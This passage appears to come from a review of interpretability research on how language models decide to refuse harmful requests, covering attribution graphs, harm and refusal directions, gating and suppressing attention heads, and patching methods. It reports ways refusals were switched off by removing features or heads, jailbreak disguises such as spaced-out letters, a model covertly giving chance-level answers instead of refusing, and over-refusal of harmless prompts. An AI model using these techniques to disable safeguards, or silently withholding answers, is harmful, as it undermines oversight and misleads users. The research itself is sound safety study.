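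Claude's transcoder has 30 million features, but the method also works on a smaller scale. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) built graphs for open Qwen-3 models, limited to the 7,500 most influential features. This took a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Those features and the word "make" activate features for making a bomb, which in turn activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. The weapon-request features combine with features for a dialogue between a user and an assistant to activate features for harmful requests and refusals, which raise the probability that the response begins with "I". Because the dialogue features contribute, a passage about bomb-making in a novel wouldn't necessarily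 activate the same refusal features.

One graph describes only one prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues also estimated the average strength of connections between features across many texts. The features that fed into a feature for harmful requests in general often represented particular kinds of harm. They also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Claude refused.

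The influential features fell into two connected groups. The first responds to particular dangerous things, such as backdoors in computer security, mostly in ordinary text. These features activate the second group, which responds to many kinds of harmful request, mostly in conversations with an assistant. This grouping agrees with Yeo and colleagues' division, although Lindsey and colleagues didn't limit their search to features that resemble a refusal direction. The features' output vectors also formed several loose clusters, so the general part of the mechanism is probably more complicated than one yes-or-no classifier.

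### Refusals that the graphs don't explain

The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a series of informal research notes, describes a refusal with a different cause. A user again asked Claude how to make a bomb, but with spaces between the letters of "bomb". The graph contained no features for making a bomb, and the word "make" contributed little to the refusal. The researchers therefore predicted that Claude would still refuse if "make" were changed to "detect". It did, although it answered the same harmless question when "bomb" was spelled normally.

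The graph led to a surprising prediction that turned out to be correct, which is a good result for the method. However, the researchers couldn't find the original cause. The bomb feature, the obvious candidate, was even more active on the harmless question that Claude answered. When they traced the harmful-request features back further, they mostly reached error nodes, which have no interpretation. They suspect that the spacing resembles disguises Claude learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature showing this.

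When Claude refused the harmless version, it said it wouldn't give advice about "creating" explosives, though the user had asked about detecting them. A separate graph for that word traced it to the topic of bombs and to the model already refusing. Inhibiting the refusal features supported this explanation. The stated reason for a refusal can therefore result from the refusal, as the reader of Lee and colleagues' study argued.

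Labels can also mislead. When Anthropic used more varied prompts to test a feature that seemed to represent bomb-making in the public examples, a question about the slang meaning of "bomb" activated it more strongly than a request for bomb-making instructions (113.5% versus about 89% of its maximum in those examples). A researcher who relied on the public examples would have put this general bomb feature in the wrong place in the chain.

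The graphs also can't show why a refusal failed to occur, since they contain only active features. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that required Claude to work out the word "bomb" from a puzzle. Claude began to answer before it refused. They suspected that Claude had recognized the topic but hadn't connected it with the request for instructions. To test this, they strongly activated a feature representing bomb-making just after the word, which could make Claude refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%.

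The test worked only when the attention patterns could change, so part of the mechanism was missing from the graph. The November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examines such a mechanism using 129 two-option questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When each question followed a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Claude still answered, so this is a way of withholding information without a written refusal.

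A feature for the correct answer still indicated the right option in about 93% of cases, but some attention heads that normally carry the right answer forward no longer favoured it. When the prompt included the statement of harmful intent, a feature usually associated with refusing and offering an alternative interacted with features for harmful phrases and lowered attention to the text containing those phrases. Weakening this one feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

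Harm detection was harder to control through a single feature. Weakening a harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't reliably restore right answers, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. This intervention also had to cover more layers. Anthropic suggests that the model may combine many harm signals from different layers before they reach the refusal feature. That would fit the counts in Yeo and colleagues' study, where specific features differ by category but a small set recurs across categories. Unknown contributions from the reconstruction error could also explain part of the difference.

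### Necessary but not sufficient

A harm feature can be necessary for refusal without being sufficient. COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) reports a case in gpt-oss-20b, an open mixture-of-experts reasoning model with 24 layers. The researchers trained transcoders and found features active only on harmful prompts. The model stopped refusing when they removed these features, but activating them on benign prompts, even very strongly, didn't make it refuse.

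If the model refused whenever a sum of harm signals passed a threshold, adding enough activation to these features would have caused a refusal. The decision may also need something that the benign prompts lacked. For example, Claude's response to bomb requests depends on the topic combining with a request to make one. Or a later step may limit the effect of these features. Strong artificial activation may also differ so much from normal activation that later layers don't respond to it as a sign of harm.

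The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues passes both tests. Lee and colleagues showed that their features were sufficient for refusal, but only on prompts chosen to be close to the border between compliance and refusal, and they didn't test whether any refusal depended on those features. Anyone who claims that a harm feature "causes refusal" should therefore say which prompts the researchers used. Many features may be enough to make a model refuse a prompt it already nearly refuses, but perhaps only the refusal direction would be enough to make it refuse a request for a cake recipe.

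A component can also be sufficient for refusal without being necessary. If a request involves both fraud and violence, the features for either harm might be enough to cause a refusal, so the model would still refuse if only one set were removed.

gpt-oss-20b seems to have a similar separation across its layers. A probe could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with 91% accuracy by layer 7, but COAI Research found that the model settled on refusal only around layer 20. *SAFEx*, another study of mixture-of-experts models, found separate groups of experts for detecting harmful content and for controlling the response, which supports this interpretation.

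### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested the distinction with directions instead of features in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The usual comparison of refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones can't separate the two signals, because harmfulness and refusal change together. The researchers therefore added harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They examined each prompt at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token before the answer.

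The mistaken cases grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's behavior at the last template token. A harmful prompt that the model answered was closer to other harmful prompts than to harmless ones at the first position, but closer to the prompts that the model answered at the second. The model may therefore represent a request as harmful at one position and still start its answer in a state typical of compliance.

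The difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless prompts, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They added a question to each prompt, for example:

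"Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'."

For a request about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first result is strong evidence that the direction doesn't simply promote refusal words. It normally makes the model refuse, but it made the model say yes when "yes" meant that the request was harmful. The second result is harder to interpret because "No" can also express refusal. The refusal direction might leave the model's judgment of harm unchanged, or it might change that judgment but promote "No" so strongly that the answer stays the same. Repeating the test with neutral labels such as "A" and "B" would distinguish between these explanations. In an online discussion of the study, a reader asked whether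 a direction that produces "No" causes true refusal. The researchers replied that its effect may be shallower than a decision to decline and may consist mainly of promoting refusal words.

How separate the harm and refusal directions are depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) found that they are closely aligned at mid-depth in Llama-3.1-8B and furthest apart in late layers, with a similar structure in five model families. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan compared the harm direction with the change that accompanies refusal, and the cosine similarity didn't exceed 0.10 at any layer. That change isn't the same as the usual refusal direction, so a single similarity figure is hard to interpret without knowing the layer, the position and how the researchers calculated each direction.

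Results for refused harmless prompts depend on the method. In the clustering experiment, these prompts were close to refused harmful prompts at the last template token. But when Maskey and colleagues compared prompts by their projection onto the refusal direction at layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmless prompts overlapped with harmless prompts that the model answered. The refused harmless prompts may share something with refused harmful ones that the refusal direction doesn't capture. If so, some mistaken refusals come from a different signal, which a study based only on this direction would miss.

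Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. This matches the feature studies, in which many harm-specific signals lead to a smaller common set. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study of 39 training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, found that the directions for different kinds of harm occupy a shared, structured space rather than merging into one direction. It also warns that such directions can reflect superficial differences in wording.

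A model's refusals may depend on only a small part of what it represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B by exchanging parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. The model's moral judgments changed more as he exchanged more of the directions that represent moral content, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after a single harm direction. About three-quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the moral directions, so the harm direction is only part of the cause. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on broader moral content. The sample was too small to settle the question for Qwen2.5-7B.

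A feature that looks like a detector for a particular harm may respond partly to individual words. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found that harm-related words shift the model's internal state just before the answer along a shared direction in eight models, whether or not the words matter to the request. They used this direction to rank a model's whole vocabulary. Adding a high-ranking word to the end of a benign prompt was enough to make the model refuse, and replacing such a word with a low-ranking synonym made an answer more likely. Researchers can check whether a feature responds to vocabulary by using the same word in harmful and harmless requests.

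## Finding the attention heads that carry the decision forward

Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's instruction, but the model starts its answer at the last template token, so some attention heads must carry the decision forward between these positions. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues attributed safety to a small number of heads. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank later tried to identify which heads start the refusal signal and which strengthen it.

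His main model, Qwen3-8B, has 1,152 attention heads in 36 layers. L17.H17 is head 17 in layer 17. He used 24 matched pairs of prompts to find candidate heads and 120 to confirm them. Each pair has a question that is politically sensitive in China and a control question about another country, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the same question about the Berlin Wall. He ranked the heads in three ways, and the rankings disagreed.

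### What each head adds to the output

Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's own output favors a refusal. Frank calculated it in four steps:

1. Take the vector that the head adds to the stream at the last token of the prompt.
2. Rescale it by the same factor that the model applies to the whole stream before computing the logits.
3. Take its dot product with a vector d, which is the average output vector of several refusal tokens minus that of the first meaningful word of the model's answer to the control prompt.
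4. Do the same for the control prompt and subtract the result.

A positive score means that the head contributes more to a refusal on the sensitive prompt than on the control. One pass per prompt gives the scores of all 1,152 heads. L35.H25, in the last layer, had the highest score. L17.H17, which Frank eventually called the gate, ranked 149th on the 24 pairs and 292nd on the 120.

The top of this ranking depended a lot on the prompts. When Frank resampled the 24 pairs, the overlap with the original top ten was only 0.66, where 1 means identical lists. But the gate ranked between 277th and 314th under four related definitions, so its low rank wasn't due to chance in sampling or to the choice of d.

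### Changing one head at a time

The second method intervenes on each candidate head. Frank first calculated a detection direction, which separates sensitive prompts from controls in the residual stream. He then found the matching direction q inside the head and changed the head's activation z to

z′ = z − 5(z · q)q

Subtracting the component once would remove it, so subtracting it five times, which he describes as weakening the direction, reverses it and turns a value of 1 into −4. The effect may therefore be larger than that of an ordinary ablation. The subtraction doesn't change the rest of the head's activation.

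Frank measured how changing each head affected the likelihood of the control answer, which is lower after the sensitive prompt than after the control prompt. Changing L22.H7 closed 8.8% of this gap, more than changing any other head. L17.H17 ranked sixth, at 1.8%. This ranking was more stable, with an overlap of 0.92 under resampling. With more prompts, the same three heads in layers 22 and 23 stayed on top, although about half of the heads ranked 7th to 20th changed.

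### Swapping a head between two prompts

Frank's third method applies activation patching to one head. Let ℓ(s) be the negative log-likelihood per token of the control answer after the sensitive prompt, and let ℓ(c) be the same quantity after the control prompt. A higher value means the answer is less likely.

gap = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)

necessity = [ ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with the head's activation from c) ] / gap

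sufficiency = [ ℓ(c, with the head's activation from s) − ℓ(c) ] / gap

Frank averages the differences over all pairs before dividing. Suppose ℓ(s) is 3 and ℓ(c) is 2, so the gap is 1. If the head's control activation lowers ℓ(s) to 2.9, its necessity is 10%. If its sensitive activation raises ℓ(c) to 2.05, its sufficiency is 5%.

Swapping takes roughly four passes for each head on each pair, so testing every head in Qwen3-8B on 120 pairs would take more than 550,000 passes. Frank tested the ten heads that ranked highest in the second test. Among these, L17.H17 had the strongest combination of necessity (1.13%) and sufficiency (0.34%).

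| Method | Top head | Rank of L17.H17 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | L35.H25 | 149th of 1,152 |
| Changing one direction in a head | L22.H7 | 6th |
| Swapping the head's activation | L17.H17 | 1st of 10 |

In Frank's terms, a gate is both necessary and sufficient, while an amplifier is necessary but largely insufficient, so it can strengthen a signal but not start one. The attention patterns fit these roles. The gate, L17.H17, attended mainly to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on controls. The amplifiers attended mostly to formatting and position tokens.

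Low sufficiency doesn't by itself show that a head comes later in the chain, though. An amplifier's activation from the sensitive run already includes whatever the gate contributed there. In Heimersheim and Nanda's Nobel Prize circuit, the last component was the sufficient one. An amplifier with low sufficiency probably works only in combination with other signals, and showing that it depends on the gate requires a different test.

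### Why a head with almost no direct effect can matter

Frank set the gate's output to zero and repeated the direct logit attribution for six later heads. Five of them contributed less to refusal. The largest drops were 0.028 for L22.H7 and 0.020 for L23.H2, while L22.H6's contribution rose by 0.018. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average. Removing a random head at a similar depth weakened them by 3.9% on average, and by 7.7% in the most extreme of ten cases.

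A head can affect refusal through later heads that respond to its output. Suppose a gate head writes a vector that the output layer barely responds to, so it directly adds only 0.01 to the refusal score. Twenty later heads respond to the same vector, and each adds 0.05. Direct logit attribution assigns 0.01 to the gate and a total of 1.00 to the later heads, but removing the gate lowers the refusal score by 1.01. In Qwen3-8B, head L17.H17 directly contributes less than 1% of the output signal.

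The amplifiers that Frank tested also contribute less than 1% of the direct signal each, so the experiment found small changes in small contributions. Most of the direct signal comes from elsewhere. The MLPs supply about 23% of it on the 120 pairs, and other late heads supply more than the tested amplifiers do. It is more important to know how much these larger contributors depend on the gate, which can't be determined from six selected heads.

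Removing a head also changes the length of the final stream, which changes how every other head's contribution is rescaled. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the gate candidate in layer 13 seemed to weaken a head in layer 12 slightly, although that head can't depend on a later layer. Frank leaves this head out of his count. The drops in two of the three later heads were about five and nine times as large, so rescaling probably doesn't explain them.

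In Phi-4-mini, removing the gate weakened three of five later heads. But L16.H13, the top amplifier, favored refusal more strongly without the gate. This doesn't fit a simple chain in which the gate starts a signal and the amplifiers boost it.

### How much the gate controls

The gate's swap effect in Qwen3-8B is unlikely to be due to chance. Frank multiplied the gate's necessity by its sufficiency, then recalculated the product 10,000 times, randomly reversing the signs of the pairs each time. None of the recalculated products was as large as the original.

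But 1.13% is a share of a gap in the likelihood of an answer, and much of that gap may come from the change of topic. A head that only copied the place name to later positions could be both necessary and sufficient, and it would also attend to the sensitive word. Swapping activations between two harmless questions about different places would help distinguish such a head from a gate for sensitive content. The copying head should still have an effect in that test, whereas the gate should have very little.

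In Frank's automated count, Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts, all eight about Tiananmen Square and one about Falun Gong. It answered the others factually, evasively or with a slant. The count depends on what one calls a refusal. In another run, the automated check again found nine, but two human raters marked 22 and 44 of the same answers as refusals. The Qwen results are therefore evidence about how a model handles political topics, and only indirectly about how it declines harmful requests.

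Frank's best evidence on harmful requests comes from Phi-4-mini, where human raters labeled 33 answers per condition without knowing which condition each came from. The model refused all 33 requests without an intervention, 32 when he intervened on the gate alone, and only 8 when he intervened on ten heads spread over several layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the gate's necessity was 8.45%, the highest of the three models, but intervening on all the groups of heads he had identified reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29, by an automated count. A head's swap effect is a poor guide to whether the model would still refuse without that head.

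### Larger models

Frank also screened nine other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but did not test whether later heads depended on the candidate heads. Four model families included a smaller and a larger model. The table shows the strongest effect of changing one direction in a head, in nats per token, and the necessity of the best head in the swap test.

| Family | Parameters | Effect of changing one head | Necessity in the swap test |
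|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B → 9B | 1.015 → 0.129 | 8.4% → 1.9% |
| Phi-4 | 3.8B → 14B | 1.422 → 0.083 | 3.4% → 2.6% |
| Qwen3 | 8B → 32B | 0.137 → 0.105 | 1.1% → 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B → 72B | 0.906 → 0.016 | 2.4% → 1.3% |

Changing a single head had a smaller effect in the larger model in every comparison, by a factor of 1.3 in Qwen3 and about 57 in Qwen2.5. Necessity rose in Qwen3, fell much less in the other comparisons, and was at least 1.0% in all twelve models. It may have fallen less because a swap replaces the head's whole activation, so it doesn't depend on picking the right direction inside the head. Larger models also have more heads that could contribute to the same effect or compensate for each other.

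If changing the heads of a 72-billion-parameter model one by one has almost no effect, an auditor still can't conclude that refusal doesn't depend on attention heads. Swapping is a better way to look for candidate heads. Frank called it "the only reliable audit" at scale in the abstract listed for ICML 2026, but in the current version he says only that it remains informative.

The best swap candidates in the four larger models sit between 79% and 99% of the way through the layers, which is late for a gate, and Frank says the screens don't show that these heads trigger anything. The candidates also change with the method and the prompts. In Llama-3.3-70B, one screen identified a head in layer 77 and another a head in layer 26. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when the number of pairs rose from 16 to 120. An audit should therefore find the heads again for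 each model, use at least a hundred pairs, and confirm the result on complete answers with several heads changed at once.

### A swap test on harmful requests

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, tested a similar chain on harmful prompts in six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompt pairs differ by one word, such as a request to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. They looked for detection heads, which attend more to the changed word when it is harmful, and refusal heads, which write along the refusal direction while the model produces its answer. They then swapped the output of all the detection heads between the prompts in each pair, kept everything else before the refusal heads fixed, and measured how much the refusal heads contributed.

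In five models, putting the detection heads' neutral outputs into the harmful run removed 19.5–34.6% of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution. Putting their harmful outputs into the neutral run produced 39.4–70.6% of it. These effects are much larger than Frank's, partly because Chu and colleagues swapped a group of heads and measured a signal closer to refusal than the likelihood of an answer. Adding the harm signal had a larger effect than removing it, which could happen if other components still supply the signal when the detection heads don't. For Frank's gate in Qwen3-8B, removal had the larger effect.

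Llama-3-8B was the exception, with 0.7% and 18.2%. Chu and colleagues suspect that the link between detection and refusal is more diffuse in this model, or that some of the signal bypasses the detection heads. Finding the chain in five models therefore doesn't establish that a sixth has it, even one of similar size.

They also strengthened the heads and checked the answers. Most of the models already answered nearly all plainly harmful prompts safely, so only Guanaco-7B had much room to improve. Its rate of safe answers rose from 64% to 73% with the strongest detection heads doubled, to 76% with the refusal heads doubled, and to 85% with both. But when Chu and colleagues made such changes permanent, and in certain models strengthened some neurons too, five of the six models also refused more harmless prompts that sounded suspicious. In Guanaco, these refusals rose from 19.7% to 26.2%. Some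 of the gain in safety therefore comes from the models refusing more in general.

Different heads may also contribute to refusals made for different reasons. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared safety refusals with refusals due to missing knowledge in three models. Most heads contributed little to either kind. A few contributed to both, and others mainly to one, so a head that contributes to refusals isn't necessarily a safety component.

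### Where heads attend and what they copy

A head can carry a signal by changing which positions it attends to or by changing what it copies from them. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) separated these two effects for a refusal vector added to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated each model as a network of connections between components and traced the vector's effect over complete answers. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the next-word scores. In the Gemma and Llama models, random sets of connections twice as large recovered less than 10%.

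Almost none of the strongest connections led into the part of a head that determines where it attends. To test whether the vector's effect depends on where heads attend, Cheng and colleagues added the vector but held the attention patterns at their normal values. The vector alone made Gemma refuse every harmless test prompt, and with the patterns fixed, Gemma still refused 97% of them. When they instead fixed the content that the heads copy, it refused 43%. Averaged over the three models and both kinds of prompt, fixing the patterns reduced the effect by 8.83%, and fixing the content reduced it by 64%.

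This need not conflict with a gate that works by attending to a sensitive word. Cheng and colleagues added the vector to Gemma at layer 15, two layers after Frank's gate candidate, and they added it at every token, so a later head can pick it up wherever it attends. In an ordinary refusal, some head first has to find the harmful words. Adding the vector supplies the refusal signal directly and skips this step, so their result shows how later heads pass on a refusal once the signal exists.

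The MLPs also pass on much of the vector's effect. Removing its direct effect on them reduced the total effect by 45%, close to the 47% reduction from removing its direct effect on what the heads copy. A search limited to attention heads would miss much of what the MLPs pass on.

Cheng and colleagues also compared vectors from three methods in the Gemma and Llama models. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but they acted through nearly the same connections. For all three, Gemma's head L16.H1 copied information that favored words like "forbidding" and "prohibition". This supports the view that many directions can feed into one refusal mechanism.

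### Heads that suppress refusal

Some attention heads make refusal less likely. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer's activations and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted refusal score on harmful requests rose and stayed high during the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last few tokens.

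Those tokens are the fixed markers that end the reasoning. They are the same for harmful and harmless requests, so whatever causes the drop must reach them through attention. Yin, Leong and colleagues gave the probe each head's output separately, which is direct attribution with a probe instead of refusal words. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the score.

Removing some of these heads reduced harmful outputs to below 10%. Before the removal, two of the models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to 31–32% of the requests in one standard test. The paper reports removing 3% of heads, but it isn't clear whether this means 3% of all heads or 3% of the suppressing ones.

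The probe learned from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, so a high score may indicate that a request is harmful rather than that the model is going to refuse it. The change in the answers after removing these heads is better evidence that they matter. It also agrees with Kompella and Mahajan's finding that attention in the last layers of Sarvam-30B worked against refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues warn that removing heads can harm other abilities, that models can partly compensate for the loss, and that removing many heads can make the output collapse.

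### Heads that stay active when refusal fails

Refusal can also fail because heads that normally support it become less active. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) compared plain harmful requests that two Llama models refused with disguised versions they answered. About 20 heads in each model, most of them in the first few layers, were less active on the disguised versions. Interfering with these heads stopped nearly all refusals of plain requests in Llama-3-8B, while interfering with the same number of random heads stopped about 4%. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) likewise argues that safety relies on too few heads, and proposes switching heads off during training to spread safety across more of them.

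A second group of heads, 17 in Llama-3-8B and 19 in Llama-2-7B, was more active on the disguised requests than on the plain ones. Most of these heads are in layers 5 to 12. Removing them reduced the refusal-related activation in later heads by 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2. Yin, Han and Li conclude that the models still represent the harm in requests they fail to refuse, and that these heads help sustain that representation.

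The paper's own token-level analysis suggests that the second group of heads, which stays active, may instead respond largely to the disguise. The harmful words contributed about equally little to both groups, while the wording of the disguise lowered the activity of the first group and raised that of the second. The second group could still be useful for detecting such requests, but its activity is weaker evidence that the heads carry information about the harm. Testing them on harmless requests in the same disguises would help show whether they respond to the disguise or the harm.

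## Measuring what several components do together

In Phi-4-mini, Frank's intervention on the gate head alone barely affected refusals, but intervening on ten heads together stopped most of them. Explaining such a difference requires knowing how the components' effects combine. The simplest assumption is that the effects add up.

### Adding contributions

Suppose the log-odds of a refusal would be −1 without three components, and that these components contribute 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3. The log-odds are then

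−1 + 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.0

which corresponds to a refusal probability of 0.731. The table shows the result of removing components while everything else stays the same.

| Removed | Log-odds of refusal | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| The component that adds 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| The component that adds 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.550 |
| Both | −1.3 | 0.214 |

The two removals lower the log-odds by 1.5 and 0.8 separately and by 2.3 together, so their effects add exactly. They lower the probability by about 0.35 and 0.18 separately but by 0.52 together, slightly less than the sum.

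The mismatch grows when the model is more certain. If the starting point were 2 instead of −1 and the components stayed the same, the log-odds would be 4 and the probability 0.982. The same removals would then lower the probability by about 0.06 and 0.02 separately but by 0.14 together, nearly twice the sum. Counting refusals can exaggerate the mismatch further, because removing both components might change the answer even if removing either one alone does not. A joint effect that exceeds the sum of the separate effects is therefore weak evidence of an interaction unless the researcher measured it in log-odds.

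Removing the component that contributes −0.3 would raise the probability of refusal to 0.786. Refusal-suppressing heads in reasoning models also contribute negatively. Yin, Leong and colleagues more than doubled the refusal score by removing a tenth of the heads they had identified.

### Interaction terms

When effects don't add up even in log-odds, the difference is an interaction:

interaction(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

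*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in activation patching, the joint effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their individual effects plus one interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group. Ten heads form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. The 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B form 662,976 pairs alone, so nobody can measure every interaction in a model of that size.

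Interactions between components can be so large that replacing some of them has a larger effect than replacing all of them. GPT-2 small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and researchers have identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of all 144 heads with activations from prompts that used other names, which lowered the correct name's lead in logits by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by more. Once those 26 have been replaced, replacing the other 118 as well therefore partly reverses the drop.

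Even a single component's score includes an interaction between that component and the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this interaction equals the difference between the two directions of patching, which Frank calls necessity and sufficiency. Frank's gate in Qwen3-8B had a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. By this accounting, 0.79 percentage points, or about 70% of the gate's necessity, depend on what the rest of the model computes from the sensitive prompt.

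Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the interaction, and this bound shrinks as the two prompts' activations become more similar. In a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, patching in either direction gave almost the same ranking of heads (rank correlation 0.996). In the name task, where the prompts were less similar, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. This is another reason to use prompt pairs that differ by a single word.

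Patching in both directions also helps show how two components combine. Suppose A and B together raise the log-odds of refusal by 2. The table shows how the log-odds change when a researcher removes them from a harmful run, or inserts one component's activation into a harmless run.

| How A and B combine | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Insert A | Insert B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
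| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Both are needed | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| A acts only through B | −2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that removing one component at a time misses both members of a pair when either is enough to produce the effect, and inserting one at a time misses both when both are needed. If A acts through B, removal makes it look as if both are needed and insertion makes it look as if either is enough, so neither method alone can identify the chain.

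In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the first three patterns ADDER, OR and AND gates and look for them in GPT-2 small's name task. Cutting one connection into an OR gate had little effect. Cutting two connections into an AND gate had about the same effect as cutting one, but cutting two into an ADDER gate had a much larger effect than cutting one. The connections into an OR gate almost always served the same function, while those into an AND gate usually served different ones. If refusal works similarly, two heads that detect weapons could probably substitute for each other, while a head that detects weapons and one that detects requests for instructions would probably both be needed.

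### Acting through another component

When components act in a chain, the effects of removing each one separately can add up to more than the whole signal. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the log-odds of a safe output, and a later layer doubles this to 2. Removing the early component lowers the log-odds by 2, removing the doubling lowers them by 1, and removing both lowers them by 2. The separate effects add up to 3, or 150% of the signal. Each measurement is correct, but it can't be read as that component's share of the total.

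Later layers may strengthen the refusal signal in this way in Llama 3.1 8B. Pan and colleagues found that the log-likelihood of the model's correct prediction keeps rising after accuracy levels off. The later layers would then add a safety margin to a decision that earlier layers already made.

This margin affects every test of an earlier component. If later layers double the signal, an early component that adds 0.5 ends up contributing 1.0. But the larger margin makes removing the component less likely to change the answer, so counting refusals may not reveal its effect.

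Some of the rise may come from activations usually growing longer in later layers, which can raise the confidence of a classifier that uses the raw activations. The model rescales the stream before using it, which cancels growth that affects all directions equally. Repeating the measurement on rescaled activations would show how much of the strengthening is specific to the dominant direction.

Smaller directions also act partly through the dominant one. When Pan and colleagues weakened most of the smaller directions together, the values along the dominant direction changed as well, and the model refused less. The values moved further from those of harmless prompts, so the model didn't simply start to represent the harmful requests as harmless. Very unusual values along the dominant direction may fail to trigger a refusal, or the smaller directions may also affect refusal by another route.

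A researcher can separate these routes by removing the smaller direction while holding the dominant one at its normal value. Any effect the removal still has must not have passed through the dominant direction. Yeo and colleagues held one group of features fixed in this way when they tested harm features and refusal features separately.

### Dormant features

Components can also take over each other's function. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B, later layers compensated. They called this the Hydra effect.

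Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of the same effect in refusal. They looked for sets of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B whose removal made the models comply with harmful requests. Of these features, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma had been inactive on the prompts in question.

When Prakash and colleagues removed sets of both active and inactive features, refusals stopped on about 600 prompts in Llama and about 280 in Gemma. When they left the inactive features out of the sets, those numbers fell to 372 and 103. Removing an inactive feature should change nothing by itself, so they concluded that removing the active features lets some of the inactive ones switch on and compensate. Removing the same number of random active features stopped no refusals in Llama and five in Gemma, so general damage doesn't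 explain the result.

It is less clear that the silent features are backups for detecting harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active on template tokens, nearly all of these on the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the user's request, and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the model's activations there can't depend on the request. Features that become active at this position are probably responding to the intervention itself. They can still affect refusal, because heads in later layers can attend to the opening marker.

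The evidence from Gemma is somewhat better. Its silent features became active on a wider range of tokens, and only 16% of their activity was on the opening marker. When Prakash and colleagues strengthened such features on a harmless question about meditation, Gemma's output described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher strengths the model refused to answer. These features can push the model towards refusal, although many have labels about punctuation or programming.

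### Estimating interactions between pairs

To find more features that interact, Prakash and colleagues used a factorization machine, a statistical model that makes predictions from single features and from pairs:

ŷ = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activation of feature i, wᵢ is its weight, and vᵢ is a short list of numbers the model learns for it. The dot product ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is the strength of the interaction between features i and j. Suppose two features each have an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5. Without an interaction, they contribute 1.0 together. An interaction of +0.4 raises this to 1.4. An interaction of −0.4, which might occur if the features are partly redundant, lowers it to 0.6.

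The short lists make the method practical. With 500 features, there are 124,750 pairs, too many to estimate separately from about 1,000 prompts. Prakash and colleagues instead used a list of 20 numbers for each feature, so they had to learn only 10,000 numbers.

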